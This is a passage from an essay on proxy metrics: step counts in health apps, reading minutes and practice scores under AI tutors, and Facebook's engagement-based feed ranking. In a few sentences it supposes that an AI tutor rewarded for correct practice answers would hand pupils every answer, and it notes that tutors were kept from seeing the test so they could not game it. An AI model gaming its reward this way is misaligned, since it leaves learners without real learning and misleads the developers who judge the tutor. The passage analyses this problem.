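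The harm therefore appears a week later than the benefit, and an algorithm that looked only one week ahead would send too many suggestions. This improves on HeartSteps, which represented fatigue with a count of recent prompts. But the app's perceived usefulness is hard to measure too. The designers estimate it from how often patients open pages in the app, wear the Fitbit and complete daily surveys. Patients also rate the app's usefulness each week, but those ratings received a weight of zero when the designers fitted the formula to earlier data, because the other signals already contained the same information.

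Liu and colleagues tested several versions of the algorithm on simulated patients modelled on 28 people from an earlier trial. The standard version did no better than sending suggestions at random half the time. Only one version beat random sending. It divided up the weekly reward and adjusted for perceived usefulness, and its advantage was small unless the simulation assumed that suggestions had large effects. A reward that is closer to the good can be so slow and sparse that an algorithm learns very little from it. This gives designers who must show results within a few months a strong practical reason to use steps.

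The trial was scheduled to begin in autumn 2026. There is no confirmation that it has started, so the case for ADAPT's algorithm still rests on simulations.

### A coach whose effect steps would have missed

Bloom is an exercise app from Stanford with a large language model coach called Beebo. Beebo asks users about their goals, helps them plan their week and changes the plan when it rains. In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2026) gave the full app to 26 people for four weeks and gave 28 others a version without the language model. That version still had weekly plans, reminders and a garden on the phone's lock screen that grew as people completed their plans.

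Both groups became much more active, averaging 1,680 more steps a day than in the previous three months. The participants had volunteered and were being paid, so an ordinary user would probably gain less. The coach did not add to the rise. The group with the coach gained 692 fewer steps a day than the other group, with a standard error of 432, so the difference could easily be chance. Matthew Jörke, who led the work, said "it wasn't a whole lot more exercise. It was a change in mindset" (quoted in Stanford University's *An AI health coach could change your mindset*).

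| Measure | With the coach | Without the coach |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one's present activity is good for one's health (5-point scale) | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Satisfaction with one's activity (5-point scale) | +1.4 | +1.0 |
| Finding exercise enjoyable or appealing (5-point scale) | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Confidence in being able to exercise regularly | no change | no change |
| Kinds of activity in a weekly plan | 3.8 | 2.5 |
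| People reaching 150 minutes of activity a week | 31% to 74% | 41% to 71% |

The evidence for the change in mindset is weaker than the quotation suggests. Jörke and colleagues collected many survey measures and deliberately ran no significance tests on them. Their summary mentions greater enjoyment, but the two groups barely differ on the enjoyment scale, and the claim rests mostly on interviews, some of which are persuasive. One woman had not realised that digging holes in her garden was exercise, and gradually became more confident once she did. Another participant complained that the coach kept offering to reduce the plan and was "talking me out of doing the work". Believing more strongly that their current activity is beneficial could lead either of them to keep going or to settle for less. Jörke and colleagues expect the former, based on theories of behaviour change, but four weeks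 was too short to test this.

If the change is real, a developer who compared the two versions by step count would have rejected the better one. The coach's users planned a wider mix of activities, including strength and flexibility exercises that add few steps. That may be why the groups differed more in steps, relative to the margin of error, than in minutes of exercise or calories burned.

Other measures would have favoured the coach. The share of people reaching 150 minutes of activity a week rose by 43 percentage points with the coach and by 30 without it. People with the coach also spent 5.6 times as long in the app, so a company that judged its product by time spent would have kept the coach regardless of its effect on users' health or state of mind. The trial had only 54 people, and any of these differences might vanish in a larger one. But a developer has to choose a measure before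 running the trial, and here that choice could have decided which version the developer kept.

### Does counting make walking less enjoyable?

A step count doesn't measure enjoyment, and it might also reduce it. *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (Etkin, 2016) reports six experiments on whether measuring an activity makes it less enjoyable. In one, students coloured in shapes for ten minutes, and half of them saw a running count of how many they had finished. Those who saw the count finished 8.7 shapes on average, against 6.9 for the others. They also used fewer colours, produced drawings that independent raters judged less creative, and rated their enjoyment at 4.6 out of 7 instead of 5.1. The difference in enjoyment narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it was significant in a follow-up with 160 people. The control group in the follow-up saw a changing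 letter in place of the number, so the interruption alone can't explain the result.

Etkin then gave students pedometers for a day. Some could look at the count, and others had the lid taped shut. Those who could see their steps walked more but enjoyed walking less, even though they had chosen to wear an open pedometer. In a second pedometer experiment, participants who could see their steps also felt less happy and less satisfied at the end of the day, and were more likely to describe walking as work. Etkin argues that a count draws attention to output, which people usually think about at work and ignore when they are enjoying themselves.

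An experiment on reading supports this explanation. A page count made students read more. It also made them enjoy reading less, unless the instructions had introduced reading as useful and educational. So a step count may do little harm to someone who walks on her doctor's orders, and more to someone who walks because she likes it. In the last two experiments, once the count was removed, people who had seen it did less of the activity or were less willing to continue.

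These findings call for caution because the experiments lasted between a few minutes and a day, mostly involved students and came from a single researcher. The effects on walking are also suspiciously large. Etkin reports steps on a logarithmic scale, and the gap in the first pedometer experiment implies that a typical student with an open pedometer walked about 2.6 times as far as one with a sealed pedometer. In PEARL, a month of personalised nudges added 296 steps. Arigo and colleagues (2026) found no consistent pattern of change in people's daily steps merely from being observed. Seeing a count is a stronger influence than being observed, but a factor of 2.6 is hard to believe. Perhaps some students were careless with a sealed pedometer because they couldn't see its count, although nearly all said they had worn it all day. This doubt about the step counts doesn't undermine the enjoyment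 ratings, but it weakens confidence in the comparison.

Later work suggests that the effect depends on the task. *Self-tracking in effortful activities* (Jin, Halvari and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments that extend Etkin's work to harder tasks, such as solving riddles for six minutes. Tracking raised women's enjoyment more than men's, apparently because the count made them feel more competent. When the researchers led women to overestimate their ability beforehand, the advantage shrank. Tracking that makes a stroll feel like work may encourage someone who is struggling through her first 5-kilometre run. The effect of a step counter may therefore differ between walkers, and change over time for the same walker.

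In Etkin's experiments, the harm came from seeing the number. The students with taped pedometers also generated step counts, which the researcher could read. A learning algorithm can use steps as its reward without showing them to anyone. Users of HeartSteps and ADAPT wear a Fitbit, though, which may show them the count whatever the algorithm does. A designer who wanted the information without reducing people's enjoyment could hide the count by default and show it to those who find it encouraging. This would also reduce the risk of value capture, because people are unlikely to adopt a number they never see as a goal.

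### How good a proxy steps are

Steps are a good measure of how much someone walks and, up to about 7,000 a day, a fair measure of how much walking benefits their health. Within those limits, a system that raises the count probably does some good, although PEARL's benefit was small. Steps are a poor measure of strength or flexibility, and they barely indicate whether the activity is pleasant or sociable. Etkin's evidence suggests that people who can see their count can walk more while enjoying it less.

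That last failure matters for health too. In the models of the previous section, a system drives unmeasured goods down because they compete with the measured one for resources. But enjoyment helps keep step counts up, because people who like being active tend to stay active. A system that maximised steps over ten years would therefore have to protect enjoyment, at least for people who would otherwise give up, while one that maximises steps over the next half hour can ignore it. Much of the trouble with step counts thus comes from rewarding them over short periods. But no developer can wait ten years for a reward, and ADAPT's simulations suggest that even a week is a long delay for an algorithm.

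## Reading minutes, practice scores and understanding

Measures of learning are less reliable than step counts, which rarely rise unless someone has walked. Two common measures are the time a pupil spends studying and the number of answers she gets right during practice, and both can rise while she learns nothing. They are proxies for understanding, which Grimm (2011) describes in *The Value of Understanding* as being able to "grasp" or "see" how parts of the world are systematically related.

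### Required reading time

Many primary schools tell children to read at home for a set time and record it in a reading log. Pak and Weseley (2012), in *The Effect of Mandatory Reading Logs on Children's Motivation to Read*, tested how this affects children's interest in reading by giving second- and third-grade pupils either a mandatory log or a voluntary one. Reason (2019) reports that 112 pupils took part and were assigned at random. According to Edutopia, pupils with the mandatory log had to read for at least 20 minutes, while the others could read as little or as often as they liked. After two months, the pupils with mandatory logs had lost interest in reading for pleasure relative to the others. Attitudes to reading for school got worse in both groups.

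The experiment was small and relied on children's self-reports. Both groups had logs, so the difference probably comes from compulsion rather than counting. Etkin's page-count experiment suggested that counting can also do harm, and a required number of minutes combines compulsion with counting. A child who likes reading less as a result may well read less once nobody checks the log.

A teacher writing for Reading Rockets remembers pupils who could log pages and minutes forever without finishing a book. A streak, the number of days in a row on which someone has read, is an even cruder measure. A child can keep her streak by opening an app for one minute every night, but she loses it if she reads a whole novel on Saturday and nothing on Sunday.

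### Recommended minutes and who reaches them

Makers of learning software set time targets too, and they often report that pupils who meet the target learn more. Khan Academy, which offers free online lessons and exercises, studied 99 US school districts. It found a gain of 0.26 standard deviations (SD) among pupils who used the site for at least the recommended 30 minutes a week, enough to lift an average pupil to about the 60th percentile. But *The 5 Percent Problem* (Holt, 2024) points out that only 4.7 per cent of pupils used it that much. *The solution for the 'other 95 percent' to learn math* (Horn, 2024) lists Holt's figures for three other mathematics programs: 0.20 SD for DreamBox, 0.22 for i-Ready and 0.14 for IXL. Roughly 5 per cent of pupils used each program as much as recommended.

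These figures don't show that the minutes caused the gains. According to Holt, the 5 per cent tend to come from richer families and have higher marks. They may also be more diligent or have keener teachers, and any of this could help them learn more in a year whatever software they used. Suppose a program has no effect at all, but diligent pupils gain 0.26 SD more than others every year, and only diligent pupils practise for 30 minutes a week. The vendor's comparison would then produce the published result. Researchers can adjust for things they have measured, such as last year's marks, but they seldom measure diligence.

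A company that took its own figures at face value might push every pupil to reach 30 minutes. To the extent that pupils' diligence explains the gains, this would add minutes without adding learning, weakening the link between the two. Even if the whole 0.26 SD gain were real, the average benefit per pupil would be about 0.012 SD if the other 95 per cent gained nothing.

Random assignment avoids the selection problem. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. Teachers in some of the classrooms used Guided Learning, a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini, in half of their lessons for eight weeks, with a requested total of 12 hours. Their pupils, including the 31 per cent who never used the tool, gained 0.26 SD more than pupils in the other classrooms. AI Agent Store (2026) reports a larger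 gain, 0.38 SD, among pupils who reached about 12 hours. Selection may explain the extra 0.12 SD, because the researchers chose at random which classrooms got Gemini, but not which pupils would reach 12 hours.

Time has some value as a measure. Holt's article in Education Next cites Ken Koedinger, an education technology expert at Carnegie Mellon University, for solid evidence that how much pupils practice affects how much they learn. But the vendors' comparisons can't show how much pupils learn from a given number of minutes.

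### An experiment in Turkish high-school mathematics

Correct answers look like a better proxy than minutes, since a pupil who solves more problems usually knows more. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; published in PNAS in 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested whether practice scores remain a good guide when AI helps with the practice.

The experiment took place in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Turkey, with nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15 per cent of the term's mathematics. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. Both the practice and the exam counted towards grades, so pupils had a reason to try at each.

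The classes differed only in what pupils could use during practice. Some had just their textbook and notes. Others had GPT Base, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a chat window much like ChatGPT, with a short instruction to help with the problem. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with much longer instructions. These included the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, both from the school's teachers, and directions to ask for the pupil's own work first, give small hints and never reveal the full solution.

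Scores ran from 0 to 1. During practice, pupils without AI averaged 0.28. GPT Base raised this by 0.14 (48 per cent), and GPT Tutor raised it by 0.36 (127 per cent). In the exam, pupils who had practised without AI averaged 0.32. Those who had used GPT Base scored 0.05 (17 per cent) lower. Those who had used GPT Tutor scored about the same as pupils without AI, despite their much higher practice scores.

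Many pupils seem to have simply copied GPT Base's answers, which fits the results better than the possibility that the drop came from GPT-4 teaching them wrong methods. GPT Base was right only 51 per cent of the time when the researchers asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times. Where it tended to reason wrongly, its users did worse on that practice problem, but Bastani and colleagues found no sign that they did worse on the matching exam problem. Its arithmetic slips lowered practice scores about as much as its errors of reasoning did, though pupils should have found the slips easier to catch. In the chat logs, users of GPT Base mostly asked for the answer, while users of GPT Tutor increasingly made their own attempts or asked for help.

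The pupils misjudged how the tools had affected their learning. Users of GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and users of GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they would have without it. A survey of these pupils would have given a developer no reason to change either product.

### What a reward for correct answers would select

A developer who chose by practice score would rank GPT Tutor first, GPT Base second and no AI last. This happens to put the better of the two AI designs first, but it also ranks GPT Base above no AI, even though students who practiced with GPT Base did worse on the exam than students who had no AI.

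Even GPT Tutor's lead over GPT Base in practice scores depended on GPT-4's mistakes. Bastani and colleagues estimated how practice scores varied with GPT-4's error rate. On problems that GPT-4 always got right, their estimates imply a gain of 0.362 from GPT Base and 0.337 from GPT Tutor. The difference is well within the margin of error, so practice scores on these problems do not distinguish the two designs. The matching exam estimates are −0.035 for GPT Base and +0.029 for GPT Tutor, which favour GPT Tutor but are too imprecise to establish a difference.

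Models in 2026 make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did, so the case without errors is now the relevant one. A system trained to increase correct practice answers could also go further than GPT Base and earn more reward by supplying every answer at once, ready to copy. Practice scores would approach 100 per cent, and pupils would have nothing left to work out. The failure resembles the wedding-ring example of Goodhart's law. Practice scores predicted exam scores because pupils had to find the answers themselves, and the system can raise practice scores by removing that step.

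Studies outside the Turkish school have also found that AI can improve students' practice without improving their learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, summarise 14 randomised studies that tested students without AI afterwards. In one, at the Technical University of Munich, programming students with either ChatGPT or a specialised AI tutor did better on a 90-minute exercise but learned no more than students without AI. In another, young beginners with an AI code generator outperformed the rest by 1.67 standard deviations during training, then scored about the same on a test without it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analyses millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform and concludes that generative AI reduced both study time and the knowledge pupils gained. It relied on comparisons rather than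 an experiment, setting problems that chatbots could easily solve against ones they couldn't, and supervised work against unsupervised work. A company that judged progress on such a platform by completion speed would have thought its product was improving.

Scoring rules can also discourage pupils from using material meant to help them learn. The *Education Next* article describes a mathematics program that counted watching a lesson video as a hint and took points off for it, and few pupils ever watched one.

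### AI tutors that raised scores on independent tests

Several trials from 2025 and 2026 found that AI improved learning, as measured by tests that students took without it. The largest, reported in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and technology subjects. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, such as simulated business clients for students to interview or tutors that ask questions before giving help. The researchers randomly chose which classes would get the tools immediately and which would wait a term, then compared how much each group's scores had changed from earlier years.

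Scores, mainly from supervised exams on paper, rose by 0.26 SD or 0.32 SD, depending on whether the unit of analysis was the class or the student. Plausible values range widely, from about 0.02 to 0.59 SD, because the learning analysis rests on only 44 experimental class-terms. Some of the gain may also come from instructors putting more thought into their courses rather than from the AI. Engagement and course ratings showed no detectable change, and both estimates were slightly below zero. A company that judged these tools by engagement or ratings would have had no reason to keep them.

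In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a better way to use practice data. Pupils at ten high schools in Taipei took a five-month Python course with the same AI chatbot. For half of them, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each practice problem. The other half worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard. Among the 770 pupils in the analysis, those with the algorithm scored 0.15 SD higher on a written exam taken without devices. The advantage was 0.22 SD for beginners and almost zero for pupils who already knew some Python.

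Chung and colleagues' algorithm kept a running estimate of each pupil's starting level, speed of learning and likely ceiling. Older systems often record only whether an answer is right and then classify the pupil as having learned the topic or not. This works badly in programming because pupils rarely succeed at the first attempt, often because of a typing error. The algorithm updated its estimate using a language model's assessment of how many serious attempts the pupil had made and whether she had asked the chatbot for explanations or just for answers. It then simulated possible sequences of problems and chose the next problem from the sequence with the greatest predicted progress, rather than trying to increase correct answers. Both groups completed about the same number of problems, so counting finished exercises would not have shown the improvement.

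Unrestricted chatbots can help as well. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who could use AI scored 0.28 SD higher on a test straight afterwards and 0.21 SD higher a week later, both without AI. Most who used it asked for explanations, whereas most users of GPT Base in Turkey had asked for answers. The Turkish pupils were working on set problems with one right answer, which are easy to hand over to a chatbot. Incentives alone don't explain the difference, because the undergraduates knew that they would be tested and that correct answers would improve their chances in a prize lottery, and the Turkish pupils knew that their exam counted.

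*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 2,379 undergraduates at a large US university. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD and participation on the course website by 0.90 SD. Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29 SD, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that another study by the same researcher found tentative evidence that a little AI-supported practice might help struggling middle-school pupils in mathematics. Effects in the 14 studies that Contractor and Reyes collected range from −0.19 SD, for GPT Base, to +0.86 SD, for a small group of engineering students with guidance on how to question the AI.

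| Trial | What a developer could see during the course | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Practice scores up 48% | Exam scores down 17% |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Practice scores up 127% | No detectable change in exam scores |
| Li and colleagues | No detectable change in engagement | Exam scores up 0.26 to 0.32 SD |
| Chung and colleagues | Same number of problems, more time on them | Exam scores up 0.15 SD |
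| Contractor and Reyes | Same study time, essays rated 0.34 SD better | Test scores up 0.28 SD, then 0.21 SD a week later |
| Liu, Sweet and colleagues | Participation down 0.90 SD | Final grades down 0.37 SD |

Practice scores tracked learning worst in this comparison. They rose sharply in both Turkish groups, but exam scores rose in neither. Time and participation did somewhat better. They moved in the same direction as learning in Taipei and in the US university, though they would have missed the gains that Li and colleagues found. In Taipei, extra time on the platform statistically accounted for nearly all of the gain. But nobody assigned pupils to spend more time, so that analysis has a version of the vendors' selection problem, as Chung and colleagues acknowledge. Time was probably informative there because the extra minutes came from pupils working harder on suitable problems. An algorithm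 rewarded for minutes could increase them more easily, for example by giving slower explanations.

### What understanding is, and how to test for it

Grimm (2009) writes in *Understanding* that people often count understanding among the great goods of life, and that it takes more than holding true beliefs. Fordham University's *Understanding 'Understanding'* explains in an account of his work that someone can know many facts about a subject without seeing how they relate. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding is a special kind of knowledge. Aristotle thought that to understand something is to know its causes. Others think that a person must also "grasp" the connections for herself, which she might fail to do if she merely believed a correct explanation from someone else.

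The dispute matters less for measurement than it might seem, because a person who grasps how one thing depends on another is normally able to work out how changing the second would affect the first. One of the Turkish practice problems asked for the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. A pupil can get the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, by keeping the first two terms and adjusting the constant. A pupil who understands why this recipe works knows that parallel lines have the same slope. She also has a good chance of handling a perpendicular line, for which the recipe fails, once she has thought about how its slope must differ.

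This suggests using transfer tests, in which people apply what they have learned to new cases. How much such a test shows depends on how new the cases are. The Turkish exam problems were deliberately similar to the practice problems, so a pupil who had memorised the steps could have passed. GPT Base's users fell behind even on this familiar material, which makes the harm more striking. Because the problems were so similar, the exam could also have missed a difference in deeper understanding between GPT Tutor's users and pupils without AI.

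Delayed tests show whether learning lasts. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who had AI write for them submitted better essays in the first session but had no advantage when they wrote alone a week later. Those who had used AI for explanations still showed gains. Students chose how to use AI, so the groups may have differed from the start. Delaying a test also isn't enough to make it measure understanding, because students can remember a procedure for a week without understanding it.

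Explanation tasks come closest to the philosophers' account of understanding, since students have to show how things fit together. Contractor and Reyes had students analyse, for example, which of three barriers to carbon capture matters most and support the answer with evidence. Students who had been allowed AI in the first session wrote essays that were 0.24 SD higher in quality in the second, when nobody could use it. These tasks measure understanding only when students work without AI, because a chatbot can write a good explanation for a student who couldn't give one. Essays also reward fluent writing, which is different from understanding carbon capture, and the improvement was among the largest on style and clarity.

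A defender of AI tutors can therefore reply that understanding can be measured, although it takes time and effort. This seems right. A pupil who can solve unfamiliar problems, still do so months later and explain her reasoning without help understands the topic in any sense that matters to a school. None of these three tests is enough alone, but together they leave little doubt.

The time and labor needed to measure understanding are still a serious obstacle. Chung and colleagues waited five months for one exam and hired graders to mark it. Contractor and Reyes needed three or four people to rate each essay. A practice app gets a right or wrong answer every few minutes for free, so an algorithm that learns from rewards will get far more of them from practice answers. The same difficulty arose in ADAPT when its designers replaced steps with a weekly survey.

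AI is making the better measures cheaper to collect. Contractor and Reyes also had Claude Fable 5.1, a model from Anthropic, grade the essays on the same scales the human raters used. A school could use such a model to mark explanations every week. But if a developer then trained a tutor to raise those marks, the grading model would become a reward model, with the problems described earlier. Pupils might learn to write in whatever style the model marks highly.

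Keeping the test away from the tutor reduces that risk. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI and human tutors who prepared students for the GRE, an admissions exam for US graduate schools, and found equivalent gains. The researchers never showed the AI tutors the final test and told them not to speculate about its contents, to prevent them from gaming it. An AI tutor that could see the questions might simply teach the answers, as the contractors in Texarkana did. Developers can use easily collected signals to guide a tutor from one problem to the next, as in Taipei, and use an exam the tutor has never seen to decide whether to keep that tutor. If they try hundreds of versions and keep whichever scores best, the exam becomes a target too, but that would take a long time with only one exam a term.

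Even a very good exam would not measure whether pupils still want to learn. A survey can check this with little effort. Pak and Weseley detected a loss of interest in reading by surveying pupils before the reading logs began and again two months later.

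## Comments and shares as a measure of friendship

A company that wants to promote friendship must either infer it from what people do or ask them about it, because friendship has no equivalent of the supervised exams schools use to test understanding. Facebook did some of both in January 2018, when it began ranking its News Feed for "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). An algorithm orders the feed, which is the list of posts people see when they open the app.

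Facebook's stated aim was to bring friends and family closer. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wrote that connecting with people we care about can make us feel "more connected and less lonely", according to GBH's *Facebook rolls out new plan for News Feed* (2018). He said he was changing his product teams' goal from finding relevant content to "more meaningful social interactions" (MSI), according to Fortune (2018). Facebook also had a commercial reason. Users in late 2017 were commenting, liking and resharing less than before, according to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on leaked company documents. The company built the first version of MSI in little more than a month.

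Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, announced the change in *Bringing People Closer Together*. He promised to favour posts from friends and family over public content, and to favour posts likely to inspire "back-and-forth discussion in the comments". These promises can conflict, because people also go back and forth when they argue with strangers.

### How the feed scored a post

Facebook (2021) published the general formula. For each post and each viewer, the system calculates

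V = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₖYₖ

where each Y is the predicted probability that the viewer will take some action, such as liking the post or commenting on it, and each w is the weight of that action. Posts with a higher V generally appear higher in the feed.

Metz lists the points Facebook assigned for the first half of 2018. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned 5, and a reply to an event invitation earned 15. A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Facebook could then multiply the total by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

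To choose these weights, the company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful. Respondents cared more about who had interacted with them than about the type of interaction. The company also used experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments to predict how many more posts the recipients would write. The weights therefore partly reflect what keeps people posting, which may differ from what makes them feel close to others. The scoring treated a cruel comment the same as a kind one of the same length. Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a research nonprofit, told CNN that the document didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

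This invented example uses the 2018 points as weights and assumes a multiplier of 1 for friends. Ana's friend writes that his mother is home from hospital, and a member of Ana's neighbourhood group, whom she hardly knows, posts a furious complaint about parking. Ana would probably answer her friend with "Wonderful news!", which is too short to be significant, and the example gives short comments no points.

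| Predicted action | Points | Friend's news | Angry thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 40% → 0.4 | 10% → 0.1 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 20% → 1.0 | 20% → 1.0 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 5% → 1.5 | 20% → 6.0 |
| Total | | 2.9 | 7.1 |
| After the closeness multiplier | | × 1 = 2.9 | × 0.5 = 3.55 |

The angry thread comes first, even though the multiplier halves its score. If a complete stranger had written it, its score would fall to about 2.1 and the friend's news would rank first. The multiplier gave friends' posts some advantage, but a post that provoked enough long comments could still outrank them.

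### What Facebook found and changed

An internal note from November 2019, which Metz quotes, called MSI "beneficial for most metrics" during 2018. Likes and comments between users, daily users, revenue and time spent looking at feeds all rose. None of these measures closeness or loneliness, the reasons Zuckerberg had given for the change. By early 2019 the ranking team had decided that optimising for MSI was "no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions". The team was judging a proxy for friendship by its effect on a cruder proxy, the number of visits.

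A less favourable internal memo from November 2018 found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that the new ranking caused the negativity. In April 2019 another internal note reported complaints from European political parties that the change had pushed them towards negative posts. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative. Parties have a motive to blame Facebook for their own choices, but their account fits the incentives the new ranking created. Their behaviour also looks more like gaming a measure than value capture, since many of them worried about the effect on democracy.

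Outside evidence also supported this. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report that the change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns, and that the "angry" reaction dominated many pages. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, an average post scored a few hundred points, but scores could reach a billion or more. Scores that extreme may reflect heavy-tailed errors, such as counting a long quarrel as a sign of friendship.

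*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook had counted emoji reactions, including "angry", five times as much as likes since 2017. Facebook later cut the angry reaction to 1.5 points and then, in a change planned for around October 2020, to zero. Staff had discussed with the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable", according to a document that Metz quotes. Werdmuller notes that the cut to zero had no effect on engagement. In the example above, that cut would lower the angry thread's score only to 3.05, still above the friend's 2.9, because most of the thread's points come from comments.

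A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that MSI had not been a "sea change", since the company already used likes, comments and shares. She said the company had run three tests before the launch and continually refined the formula using research and user feedback.

### Friends' posts and time targets in 2026

Meta, Facebook's parent company, says the feed uses more than 100 prediction models. One still predicts whether a person will "meaningfully interact" with a post, but time spent viewing the post can now contribute to that prediction. Viewing time earned no points under the 2018 system.

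Friends' posts have become a small part of what people see on Facebook and Instagram. Judge James Boasberg, who ruled for Meta in a US antitrust case in November 2025, found that people spent 17 per cent of their time on Facebook and 7 per cent of their time on Instagram viewing friends' content, according to PPC Land's *Federal court dismisses FTC antitrust case against Meta*. Shopifreaks' *Meta tells the appeals court the FTC’s monopoly case fails* (2026) reports that Meta's appeal brief in August 2026 put friends' posts at under 15 per cent of the Facebook feed and 5 per cent of Instagram's. Meta had a reason to stress low figures, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had accused it of monopolising sharing between friends.

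These figures don't show that friendship itself has declined. Tech Policy Press' *Key excerpts* quotes an opinion in which Boasberg observed that people now tend to share by private message. According to techyes' *FTC v. Meta*, Facebook head Tom Alison testified that friends' content had fallen mostly because users were posting less.

The same trial showed that the meaningful social interactions (MSI) score can fall while people share more of their own posts. techyes' *Getting people to share more with their friends isn’t always worthwhile* describes the experiment, which comes from a 2021 company presentation. Users shared more original posts, but they spent less time on the app and opened it less often, and the MSI score fell. Perhaps the extra posts were dull and friends had little to say about them.

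Other court cases have disclosed targets for how much time users spend. Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg set a goal in a 2015 email of raising users' time by 12 per cent in 2016. The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’* reports that a 2016 email named "teen time spent" as Instagram's overall goal. Zuckerberg conceded in a deposition that time had been a major goal, but said the company had focused on other metrics since some point in 2017 (Lee, *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*, 2026).

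*Takeaways*, by Duffy, Delouya and Miracle, describes a later document, from 2022, that complicates this account. The document listed "milestones" for Instagram, with average time rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg replied that milestones were not goals, only what the company expected if it did good work. Fortune (2026) reports his "basic assumption" that people will use something more if it is valuable. But people also use things more out of habit, and a session count can't distinguish that from valuable use either. A forecast that managers track can work much like a target, though the document alone doesn't show that this one did.

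In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, a day after a verdict in a New Mexico case, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). In August Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the proposed terms include a hard cap on children's daily time, which the company had tried to increase, and limits on features such as like counts, which children may come to care about too much.

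### Ranking by what users say they want

Boasberg wrote that "whatever users might say they desire", videos picked for them seem to be what draws them to Meta's apps (quoted in Pixel Envy's *Meta Prevails in U.S. Antitrust Case*). *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of Twitter, now X, that shows how a feed changes when it follows what users say they want instead. The researchers recruited 806 US users in February 2023 and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated all the tweets in random order.

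The table gives the difference between the engagement-based feed and the chronological one, in SD.

| Users' ratings | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the writer expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm also chose tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD each, and readers felt worse about those opponents afterwards (0.17 SD). They also felt slightly happier (0.12 SD). Twitter had found in its own experiments that this algorithm made people spend more time on the site, but the users in the audit only slightly preferred its choices overall and liked its political choices less.

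Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the user most wanted to see. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement-based feed, and more happiness. It was also less hostile, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side, including those that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced hostility sharply without giving readers more content from their own side.

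The audit was a snapshot based on a small pool of tweets, about half of which the engagement algorithm had selected. Its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, that found ranking had no significant effect on users' dislike of the other party. So the evidence that engagement ranking selects angrier posts is much stronger than the evidence that it leaves people angrier.

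Meta has since tested surveys on a far larger scale. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI model based on user feedback* (2026) describes asking people how well a short video matched their interests and training a model on the answers. When Meta's older rules predicted that a video would match, they were right only 48.3 per cent of the time, compared with 63.2 per cent for the new model. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent and total engagement by 5.2 per cent, which suggests that asking people what they want does not have to reduce engagement.

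The company's choice of question matters, though. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, compared three questions about videos on a social media platform. Asking whether people were likely to return for similar posts improved predictions of who would come back the next day, from 78 to 83 per cent accuracy. Asking whether the video had been worth their time did not improve them. When the researchers used the question about returning to adjust the ranking, visits per user rose very slightly over 14 days, and people reported fewer posts and marked fewer as "not interested".

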